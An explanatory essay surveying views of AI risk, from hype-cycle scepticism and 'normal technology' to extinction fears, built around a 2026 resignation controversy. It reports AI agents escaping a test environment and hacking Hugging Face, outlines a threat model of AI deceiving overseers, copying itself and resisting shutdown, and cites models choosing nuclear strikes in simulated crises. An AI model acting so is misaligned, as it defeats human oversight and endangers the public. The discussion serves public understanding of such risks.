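# Views of AI risk, from hype to human extinction, and what each takes the problem to be

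## What people disagree about when they disagree about AI risk

AI risk is the harm that artificial intelligence might do, from a faulty product or a lost job to the death of every human being. Informed people disagree about it to an unusual degree. Looking at today's systems, some see an oversold product, others see an ordinary useful technology or a threat to wages, and others see the possibility of human extinction. For years researchers had this argument mostly among themselves, until it reached the general public in September 2026.

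On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and explained why on the social network X. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its chief rival, OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people doing the work believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All by the End of the Decade'*, 2026). The post passed 150 million views within days, Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he offered this as a sign that he had nothing to gain from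 talking up the company's value.

People who still worked at Anthropic then publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. In a follow-up, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI, with people less and less involved.

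The next day Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on machine learning, appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight*. The presenter asked whether he believed the chance was greater than 10%, and Hinton replied that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate", in the exchange printed in NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He also thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and said that nobody really knew how to arrive at a sensible number, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

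Others thought the warnings were fantasy. Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, called them a doom loop. He told a defence industry conference that they came from fear of data centres and of change, and that markets, cooperation within the industry and work with government could deal with the real harms, according to 杨's Chinese-language news report *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”*. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, dismissed the scenarios as "sci-fi" in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, was shocked, but suspected that some of the messaging was "PR and marketing" ahead of the two companies' stock market listings, as International Business Times reported in *Former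 Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. The newsletter Big Technology took a middle position, that the fear is sincere but the percentages are guesswork.

The size of the uproar does not show who was right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with earlier resignations. Jan Leike drew 6.1 million views when he left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar message, and Mrinank Sharma drew about one million when he left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since by September most Americans had turned against new data centres, and adds that a belief can spread simply because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

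The two sides also had the same facts. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Coxon counted such incidents among the evidence of danger in Axios's *Scoop* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, had "zero concerns" about them. He told Forlini (2026), for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did what people had asked of them and that the enclosures meant to hold them were "leaky and horribly designed". The two men drew opposite conclusions from the same break-in, so a good part of their disagreement must be about something other than the facts.

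### The basic terms

Some of the disagreement is about what words mean. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The second kind includes outcomes that people survive. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described one in which an advanced AI creates a world that looks desirable but is a "false utopia", where things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, allowed for such outcomes when he wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

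People use the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) loosely, so "strong AGI" here means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, including learning and working on its own, faster and more cheaply. The definition follows *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint essay in Asterisk in which two groups of forecasters with very different expectations looked for points of agreement. They had in mind something like "humans in the cloud". Superintelligence goes further and far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many writers treat the two as the same thing, so one forecast's date for "AGI" and another's for "superintelligence" may or may not refer to the same event.

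Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and it need not be hostile. In Bostrom's example, an AI told by its makers to produce as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth into paper clip factories, destroying people and everything they care about because they are in the way. A system that is aligned in this sense can also be dangerous, since it would help a user who wanted to make a plague.

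Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter. It can be brief. After the break-outs of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were able to pause some of their tests and add safeguards (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). People like Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in 2026, fear a lasting loss of control. He saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He still treats losing control and dying as separate steps. If superintelligence arrives without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and says that most people *could* then die.

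That leaves p(doom), the slang for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The "p" is the mathematician's sign for probability. The "doom" is what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls a catch-all, and people often give their number without a date or an exact definition. Hubinger's figure has both: all humans dead, within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which has neither. For any one person who reasons consistently, three such numbers must stand in this order:

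P(AI kills everyone within ten years) ≤ P(AI ever kills everyone) ≤ P(AI ever causes an existential catastrophe)

Each event is a special case of the next, so it cannot be more likely than the next and may be much less likely. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but a permanent loss of human power is quite likely could honestly report 2% or 40%, depending on how the question is worded. Two people who both report 10% may have different events in mind and agree on very little.

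It also isn't always clear what these numbers mean. Axios explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while an outsider hears it as a passenger would hear it from an aircraft maker's head of safety. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone giving such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). A guess can still be the best estimate available, and people who refuse to give a number still have to act on some rough sense of the odds.

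### The parts of a view

Clarifying terms resolves only some of the disagreement. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, observe in *Framing the Challenge* that debates about transformational AI conflate disagreements over timelines, capabilities and risks. From here on, a view consists of a forecast of what AI will be able to do, an account of how harm would come about (including whether anyone could undo it), and a judgment of what matters. Together these define a problem, and a person can change any one of them without changing the others.

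One disagreement is about when strong AGI will arrive. *AI 2027* describes a scenario of very rapid progress. In a 2025 essay, three of its writers gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, the year by which each thought it as likely as not to exist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, did not expect it any time soon, and thought that for at least 50 years there would be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI. People who agree on the dates can still disagree about what follows, because an ability demonstrated in a laboratory may take time to affect the world. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that technology spreads through industries only as fast as people and institutions adapt, and that worries about catastrophe often confuse what a system can do with the power it has.

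The largest divide over how AI would cause harm is whether the harm would come from people's aims or the AI's own. People might use AI to design a pathogen or cripple a power grid. Or the AI might have aims of its own, deceive the people overseeing it, copy itself elsewhere and resist attempts to shut it down. Hinton's examples on *Newsnight* included new viruses, devastating cyberattacks and chaos caused "just by talking to people", and most of these could happen either way. The remedies differ, because keeping AI from people who would misuse it doesn't stop an AI that pursues harmful aims of its own. A good deal of harm would fit neither description, since an employer can replace its staff with software that works as intended.

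People also disagree about whether society could recover from an AI failure. Amodei warned in September that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and cause billions of dollars in damage. That would be dreadful, but people would repair the machines afterwards. Those who expect AI failures to be recoverable can hope to make AI safer by studying what went wrong, as societies have done with aircraft and medicines, but nobody could apply those lessons after the permanent loss of control Christiano describes.

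People disagree about what matters most, which is a question of values that more forecasting would not settle. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, called talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense" in July 2026 and said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* emphasises that companies calling for government responsibility also want a vast expansion of data centres, which would take electricity and water from other people. Even inside one company, people who share a forecast can make different choices. Coxon and Marks both think that AI might cause human extinction within years, but Coxon quit, while Marks stays in the hope that his safety research will lower the odds.

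### Why the views do not lie on one line

Two cases show that these views can't be arranged on a single scale, with people who think AI is weak and harmless at one end and people who think it is powerful and deadly at the other.

LeCun expects AI to reach human level by stages, but puts the risk to humanity near zero, according to the French report *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. He is calm because he sees safety as something engineers design into a machine. Someone could believe the same about the safety of superintelligence and be just as calm.

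Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, is alarmed for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but finds the account of the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. Seven months earlier, he had raised an alarm of his own as the US government pressed Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of its models. A new study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London had put language models in charge of simulated nuclear crises, and according to a press account cited in *Code Red for Humanity?* (Marcus, 2026), several models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of cases. Marcus worries that officials might give these systems life-and-death decisions even though they are unreliable and make things up, and that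 a single hallucination could ruin the planet.

So a more capable and dependable model would ease the fear Marcus described there. Unless alignment improved as well, it would make Hubinger's worse.

The table lists seven views, roughly in order of how much their holders worry about extinction. Many people hold more than one.

| View | What its holders expect of AI | The problem, as they see it |
|---|---|---|
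| A cycle of hype and correction | Useful tools that fall well short of the promises, then a collapse of funding and interest like those AI has had before | Overselling: people stake money and decisions on abilities the systems lack |
| A normal technology | Large changes over decades, at the pace at which firms and institutions take up new tools | Accidents, misuse and unfair effects of a familiar kind, to which society must adapt |
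| Controllable and worth hastening | Very capable AI that good engineering keeps in hand | Fear and delay, which cost people the benefits |
| Present harms and corporate power | More of what already exists, in more places, with a few firms in charge | Harm to people now, by companies that answer to nobody for it |
| Economic upheaval | AI that does much of today's paid work, perhaps sooner than workers can find other work | Lost livelihoods, with the gains going mostly to owners |
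| Misuse, concentrated power and gradual loss of human influence | AI strong enough to arm attackers, entrench rulers or take people's place in institutions, even when it obeys | Who commands AI, and whether everyone else still has a say |
| Misaligned superintelligence | AI far beyond the best humans, possibly within years, with aims nobody intended | Nobody knows how to align it, and there may be no second try |

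## AI as a cycle of hype and correction

The calmest of the seven views rests mostly on history. Researchers have said before that thinking machines were near. Governments and companies funded the work, the machines fell short, and money and interest collapsed in what researchers call an AI winter. People who hold this view expect another winter, and they doubt the warnings of 2026 as much as the sales pitches. Someone who says AI will kill everyone by 2030 and someone who says it will cure every disease by then agree about how powerful it will be, and both will be wrong about the date if they have overestimated it.

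### Two booms and two winters

Herbert Simon, who later won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize in economics, made the best-known early forecast in a talk in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, which Simon and Newell (1958) published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. He announced that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics took seriously, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). Simon admitted that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few". One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and another played a fair game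 of checkers. Psychologists and mathematicians criticised the speech heavily, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein.

In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), quotes the line as an early example of the field's overconfidence.

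The machine did much less. Light sensors fed a layer of units through random connections. When an experimenter forced the machine to give the right answer, the active units gained strength, so similar shapes would tend to produce the same answer later. Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, a model with 100 such units for each answer would classify a new shape correctly with probability 0.85. He too imagined automatic translators and robot passengers on spacecraft, but he warned readers not to expect practical applications in the immediate future.

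More forecasts followed. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, predicted that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

By then funding was already starting to shrink. A review by the US National Academy of Sciences in 1966 found that enormous spending on machine translation had produced very little, and the US government cancelled its translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could solve only a narrow range of problems. Then the British research council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, whether AI deserved its grants. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In his survey, published with replies in Lighthill, Sutherland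 and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), he wrote that discoveries in no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised".

Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. If a problem offers ten choices at each step, a solution twenty steps long is one of 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. Programs avoided this problem when people supplied detailed knowledge of one narrow subject, but that was little help in building a general-purpose machine. Britain's academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

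During the second boom, companies applied Lighthill's diagnosis commercially through expert systems, programs that followed rules written down from what human specialists knew. One of them, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to a textbook history quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. Japan began a ten-year national project to build intelligent computers, and the United States responded with its own programmes.

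Some researchers expected trouble. At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott described a future in which every start-up fails, the funding dries up and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". He called this an "AI Winter", and it arrived about five years later. Expert systems turned out to be brittle. They failed in situations their rules did not cover, because the specialists relied on common sense that nobody had thought to write down. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

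### The argument from failed forecasts

The argument that people draw from this history has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Confident forecasts of human-level AI have failed repeatedly.
2. Today's forecasts resemble the ones that failed.
3. So people should heavily discount today's forecasts.

The view that AI moves through cycles of hype and correction is old. Around 1983 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books quoted Simon and Newell's earlier claims to cast doubt on the promises of the expert-systems boom. In 2001 American Heritage wrote that thinking computers had once seemed "right around the corner" but were now far off.

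Confident forecasts certainly did fail, though fewer of them than the legend has it. Muehlhauser went back to the originals and found that Simon's 1960 line comes from a passage about the division of labour. Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so it isn't clear that he meant human-level AI. The wildest quotation of the period appeared in Life magazine, where Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, had Minsky promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and says that a robot which could barely get down a straight corridor could, with the right equipment, explore the Moon for months. (It has Minsky worrying, too, that people might never get control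 back from the computers, so the fear is about as old as the hype.)

Most researchers were more cautious than the field's founders. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it was more than 50 years away. The boom of the 1980s was mainly about selling narrow products. One search for published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992 found only three, by two people. So AI funding has collapsed twice, but there has been only one clear wave of failed forecasts of human-level AI, and a handful of founders made most of them. A defender of the hype-cycle argument can fairly reply that these founders were wrong despite knowing more about the subject than anyone else alive.

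How closely today's forecasts resemble the earlier ones depends on what is compared, but the incentives look similar. In 1982 the MIT researcher Patrick Winston recalled that when money was scarce, the field had found itself "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Lighthill noticed that computer makers wanted a chess triumph because it would help them sell computers, and the AI companies of 2026 have far more to sell.

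The evidence has changed a great deal. Simon extrapolated from a few programs that worked on toy problems, and Lighthill complained that nothing general worked at all. Today a single language model can translate, write software and do mathematics without anyone having written out the rules of each subject for it. Present systems don't chiefly rely on blind search and hand-written rules, which did much to bring on the two winters. They may still run into an obstacle of their own, but anyone who predicts this needs to base the prediction on present systems, because the failures of the old ones don't establish it.

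How reliable AI forecasts look also depends on which past forecasts they are compared with. The founders' predictions of the 1950s and 1960s give little reason to trust today's forecasts. But Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, considers the people who were already worried about advanced AI when he first met them in 2015, and judges that they have often been right. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the years in which AI passed various milestones with the years forecasters had expected, and shows errors in both directions. AI could write simple sorting programs in 2021, five years ahead of the forecast. Forecasters also expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans in 2021, but it had not done so when the table appeared. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that much of the dispute over AI's future stems from choices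 like which past to use as a guide, because people bring different beliefs about how technologies develop, and no fact about current AI systems can settle which belief is right.

The step to the conclusion is where the argument most often goes wrong. Suppose one person thinks human-level AI will arrive in 2035 and another thinks it won't arrive before 2100. Both expect every forecast of arrival by 1980 to fail. If E stands for the failure of all those forecasts, then

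P(E | arrival in 2035) = P(E | arrival after 2100) = 1

and evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well cannot favour either. The same goes for the suspicion that human-level AI is impossible. It should have grown somewhat as the early dates went by, since their passing ruled out early arrival, but that gives no help in choosing between 2035 and 2100.

The failed predictions are evidence about how reliable the forecasters are. If experts announce a breakthrough with equal confidence whether or not one is near, their announcements carry little information, and a listener should go back to what they would have believed without them. This is a good reason to ignore a predicted date, but not to believe that the breakthrough will come late or never. John McCarthy made nearly this point in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his reply to Lighthill. He conceded that the inventors of several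 general schemes for machine intelligence had published predictions that were wrong. He still expected that somebody would most likely find an adequate scheme eventually, and only wished the inventors would express their hopes more guardedly.

Simon's list of predictions supports McCarthy's view. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. By 2026, nearly sixty years after the deadline, AI had indisputably proved important new theorems. Simon's timing was badly wrong, and an investor who believed him would have lost their money, but a forecast that computers would never do these things would have been worse.

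### Why forecasters err

Mitchell offers four reasons why experts keep making the same mistake. One is that people assume success on a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

People also misjudge which tasks are hard. Humans find chess difficult and walking down a crowded pavement easy, because perception and movement evolved over a very long time and we are unaware of the work they involve. For machines, chess tends to be the easier of the two. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed this out in the 1980s, and it is known as Moravec's paradox.

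Names can also mislead researchers. McDermott complained in 1976 that researchers called a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and so persuaded themselves that it understood. He suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone. Mitchell finds the same habit in tests with names like "reading comprehension". A model can score above humans on such a test by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions, and newspapers then report that computers read better than people do. The last fallacy she describes, and the most contested, is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain and would appear in a machine with enough computing power, without a body, emotions or a life among other people.

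Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, blames the hype on hardware. For decades the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, so programs kept improving whether or not anyone had a better idea. Mitchell quotes his suspicion that researchers took these improvements for progress when they may not have been. He also thinks people badly underestimate how hard the physical world is for robots. *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* (Hiltzik, 2026) quotes him as writing that building a robot that seemed as intelligent and attentive as a dog would be "so much harder than most people imagine".

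Brooks is unusual among sceptics for putting dates on his forecasts, in January 2018, and marking them in public every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes a section on what surprised him and what he missed. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) retired the long tables, partly because many things had gone in directions nobody had expected.

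Mitchell's account has held up only partly since 2021. She listed complex mathematics among the things machines find relatively easy, which fits the results of 2026 well. The contrast between sorting programs and laundry has also held up. But she listed "carrying on a conversation" with walking down a crowded pavement as among the hardest challenges for machines, and chatbots then became famous for conversation. She also noted that deep-learning systems made strange errors, and that nobody knew whether more data and bigger networks would fix them or whether something more fundamental was missing.

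### The record of predicted stalls

In 2022 several well-known people argued in public about whether larger language models would stop making simple mistakes. Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at sums a small child could do, such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. The blogger Scott Alexander said that larger models would get these right. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can simply be increased, guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker observed that the models of the day could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially.

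This account comes from Alexander's angry open letter to Pinker, and Pinker might well describe events differently, but the outcome is clear enough. GPT-4 could add two and one. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, also with the help of AI.

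Sceptics have two decent replies. Later models had new kinds of training as well as more data and computing power, so their success does not show that size alone would have been enough. And mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. Fisher and Severini report that some economists expect AI's gains to be much harder to achieve in work like management and design, where good results are difficult even to measure. Both replies may be right, but they are much narrower than the doubts of 2022, when critics complained that the models couldn't count trophies.

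Earlier sceptics of AI were right about many things. Muehlhauser expected to find little of value in Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI, but after reading it he judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Lighthill reported the view that general systems able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic before the year 2000, which proved right, and he declined to guess about anything later. He also wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", though machines now do it routinely. Dreyfus and Lighthill judged the methods of their time reliably, but they could not know how long an obstacle would last once researchers tried other methods. The same is true of anyone who predicts from a current model's mistakes that progress will stop there.

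Alexander accepts that improvement will level off at some point, but he argues that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect it at any particular level, least of all the present one or just short of the human one. This is fair, but it is also a problem for the optimists. Someone who expects progress to continue to superintelligence by 2030 is relying on a date just as much as Simon was, and the history of such forecasts is a good reason to distrust their dates.

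### Three things "hype" can mean

People who describe AI as hype may mean that it does not work, that it works but investors have overpaid for it, or that it works but people trust it too much. These claims need different evidence, and any one of them can be true without the others.

The stock market is poor evidence about whether a technology works. British railway shares collapsed after the mania of the 1840s, but the railways went on to transform the country. The Nasdaq index, which included many internet companies, lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. In 2005, after the crash, the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a curve to the spread of internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini note that it has since reached about 92% in the United States.

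Investors can lose heavily on a technology that succeeds later than they expected. Suppose they pay for one that they expect to start earning in five years, and it earns as much as they hoped but starts in fifteen. If they discount future money at 10% a year, the ten-year delay divides the present value of those earnings by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, so they lose more than 60% of the value they paid for. For someone worried about extinction, the same delay means ten more years to prepare.

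The first AI winter came close to being a plain technical failure, since the translation programs did not translate well enough to be useful. In the second, R1 was saving its owner millions while the industry around it headed for a collapse. If the AI companies of 2026 crash, the crash could be of either kind, and people would have to look at what the systems can do to find out which. A crash would also slow research by cutting its funding, so it would matter to people with more alarmed views, but it would not refute those views.

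Overtrust can get worse as the technology gets better. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and its users know this and check nine answers in ten. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and users miss ten of those. If a better model gets only 2% wrong, but its users are so impressed that they check only one answer in ten, they miss 18 of its 20 errors. A sceptic can therefore still worry about misplaced trust even if a model solves the Navier–Stokes problem.

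The claim that AI does not work is no longer believable as a general statement, though it can still be true of a particular product. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, found serious errors in the methods behind models meant to predict civil wars, and then similar errors in other fields, as Kapoor explains in *Beyond Superintelligence* (Singh and Kapoor, 2025). Even so, Kapoor rejects the idea that AI as a whole is a passing fad. Investors may have overpaid even if AI eventually does everything its makers promise. The advice to distrust confidently predicted dates, particularly from people with something to sell, is as good now as it was in 1984.

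This view is about how far to believe announcements about AI, and it does not show that a very capable AI would be safe. Those who hold it think the problem is false belief, which leads investors to put capital that could have gone to something useful into companies that cannot repay it, and leads organisations to buy the wrong things. An IBM executive once boasted that the company's Watson system could "read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds". A hospital manager who thought Watson could read as a doctor does would have paid for an ability it did not have. Hospital staff who believed the boast would also be likely to check Watson's output less often.

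## AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base their view of AI on the possibility that a product can do everything its makers promise and still take decades to change how people live. Their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* was about AI products that don't work as their sellers say. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their long essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which is mostly about how AI that does work affects society.

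Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean trivial, and they put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that in an ideal world they would have called their essay "AI as Technology". They added "normal" to contrast their view with that of people who treat AI as something like a new species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

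Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to come slowly even if its abilities keep growing fast. They therefore found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, and they said a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. So the mathematical results of 2026, which were awkward for people who thought AI was mostly hype, do little to strengthen or weaken this view.

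Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" as a description of AI, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool, and say that thinking of it as a humanlike mind doesn't help anyone understand its effects on society. They predict that this will stay true for as far ahead as anyone can usefully look, and that the large economic and social changes will take decades. They also say people should keep control of AI, which they think requires neither drastic laws nor a scientific breakthrough. Someone could accept the description but reject the prediction if they think AI is a tool now but won't be one in 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor call their forecast a median outcome and put no probabilities on it.

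### From a new method to a changed economy

The prediction comes from the study of diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, which can lag far behind its invention. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul, Narayanan divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Different factors limit the speed of each stage.

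Methods advance fastest, and Narayanan accepts that language models are improving rapidly, but even here there are limits. Researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when most of them neglected neural networks for decades. The essay cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Going beyond what people already know would also require experiments, such as tests of drugs or economic policies, and societies limit how fast anyone may experiment on people.

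Developers then have to turn a better model into a product. Programmers adopted AI through coding agents, much as households adopted electricity through appliances. Making a product reliable is slow when mistakes are harmful. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since a lost game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because it was unsafe to put cars that drove poorly on more roads to collect data faster.

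Products also fail in ways that tests don't catch. AI Snake Oil, the newsletter in which Narayanan and Kapoor reprinted the essay, gives the example of a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so this input helped the tool identify cases in old records, but a doctor who has already prescribed them doesn't need the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as who is likely to commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly for safety.

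Early adoption depends on people learning to use the product, and the two sides disagree even about current adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which had spread faster than the personal computer. But they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply that people were about 25% more productive in the hours when they used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which makes a feature available, from diffusion, which requires people to use it. For example, almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

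They also pointed out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. That slowdown didn't last, and by September 2026 OpenAI was counting 1.2 billion users a week. But the number of users doesn't measure how much of their work has changed. In November 2026, Lee Vinsel told historians in *How to Think About Technology* that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

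Adaptation is the slowest stage. It means changing organisations, jobs and laws to suit the technology, and Narayanan thinks it has not really started even in software. His main example is the electric factory. An older factory had one steam engine, and belts and gears carried its power to every machine. When electricity came along, owners tried replacing the steam engine with an electric power source, but this did not bring the gains they expected because the machines still stood where the belts could reach them.

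Electricity can go wherever a wire goes, so a factory can arrange its machines in the order in which the work happens, as on an assembly line. Factories took 40 years to develop this way of working, which also required new labour laws and new ways of training, hiring and firing people. Narayanan thinks that people who describe AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers are repeating the mistake of factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors without reorganising the work.

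Some simple arithmetic shows why a very able AI might still change an industry slowly. Suppose a medicine takes two years to design and eight to test and approve. If AI cut the design time to nothing, the medicine would still take eight years, and development would be only 1.25 times as fast. In general, if AI can eliminate a fraction f of the time that a process takes, and the rest stays as it was, then

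speed-up ≤ 1 / (1 − f)

and more intelligence doesn't raise the limit unless it also raises f. Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find that the parts of a workflow that AI speeds up were not the ones holding it back, because earlier technology had already sped them up. The parts that do hold it back often involve regulation or a need for many people to agree. American air traffic control still uses equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see what the delay costs.

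AI differs from electricity in ways that could speed up its adoption. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories, whereas an office worker can start using a new model in a browser the day it comes out. An AI system might also help a firm plan its own reorganisation, which an electric motor could not do. That could make reorganisation, the slowest stage, shorter than it was for electricity, though nobody has shown by how much. The history of electricity makes "decades" a reasonable starting guess for how long an economy takes to reorganise, but it can't rule out ten years.

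### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor leave superintelligence out of their forecast because they think the usual idea of it is incoherent. That idea places different species on a single scale of intelligence, with AI moving far up it. They object that nobody has properly defined intelligence across species, let alone shown that one number can measure it. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues that general intelligence can't be reduced to a single quantity without arbitrary choices. It infers that a system's obvious blunders don't prove it lacks outstanding general intelligence, a conclusion sceptics of AI may not like.

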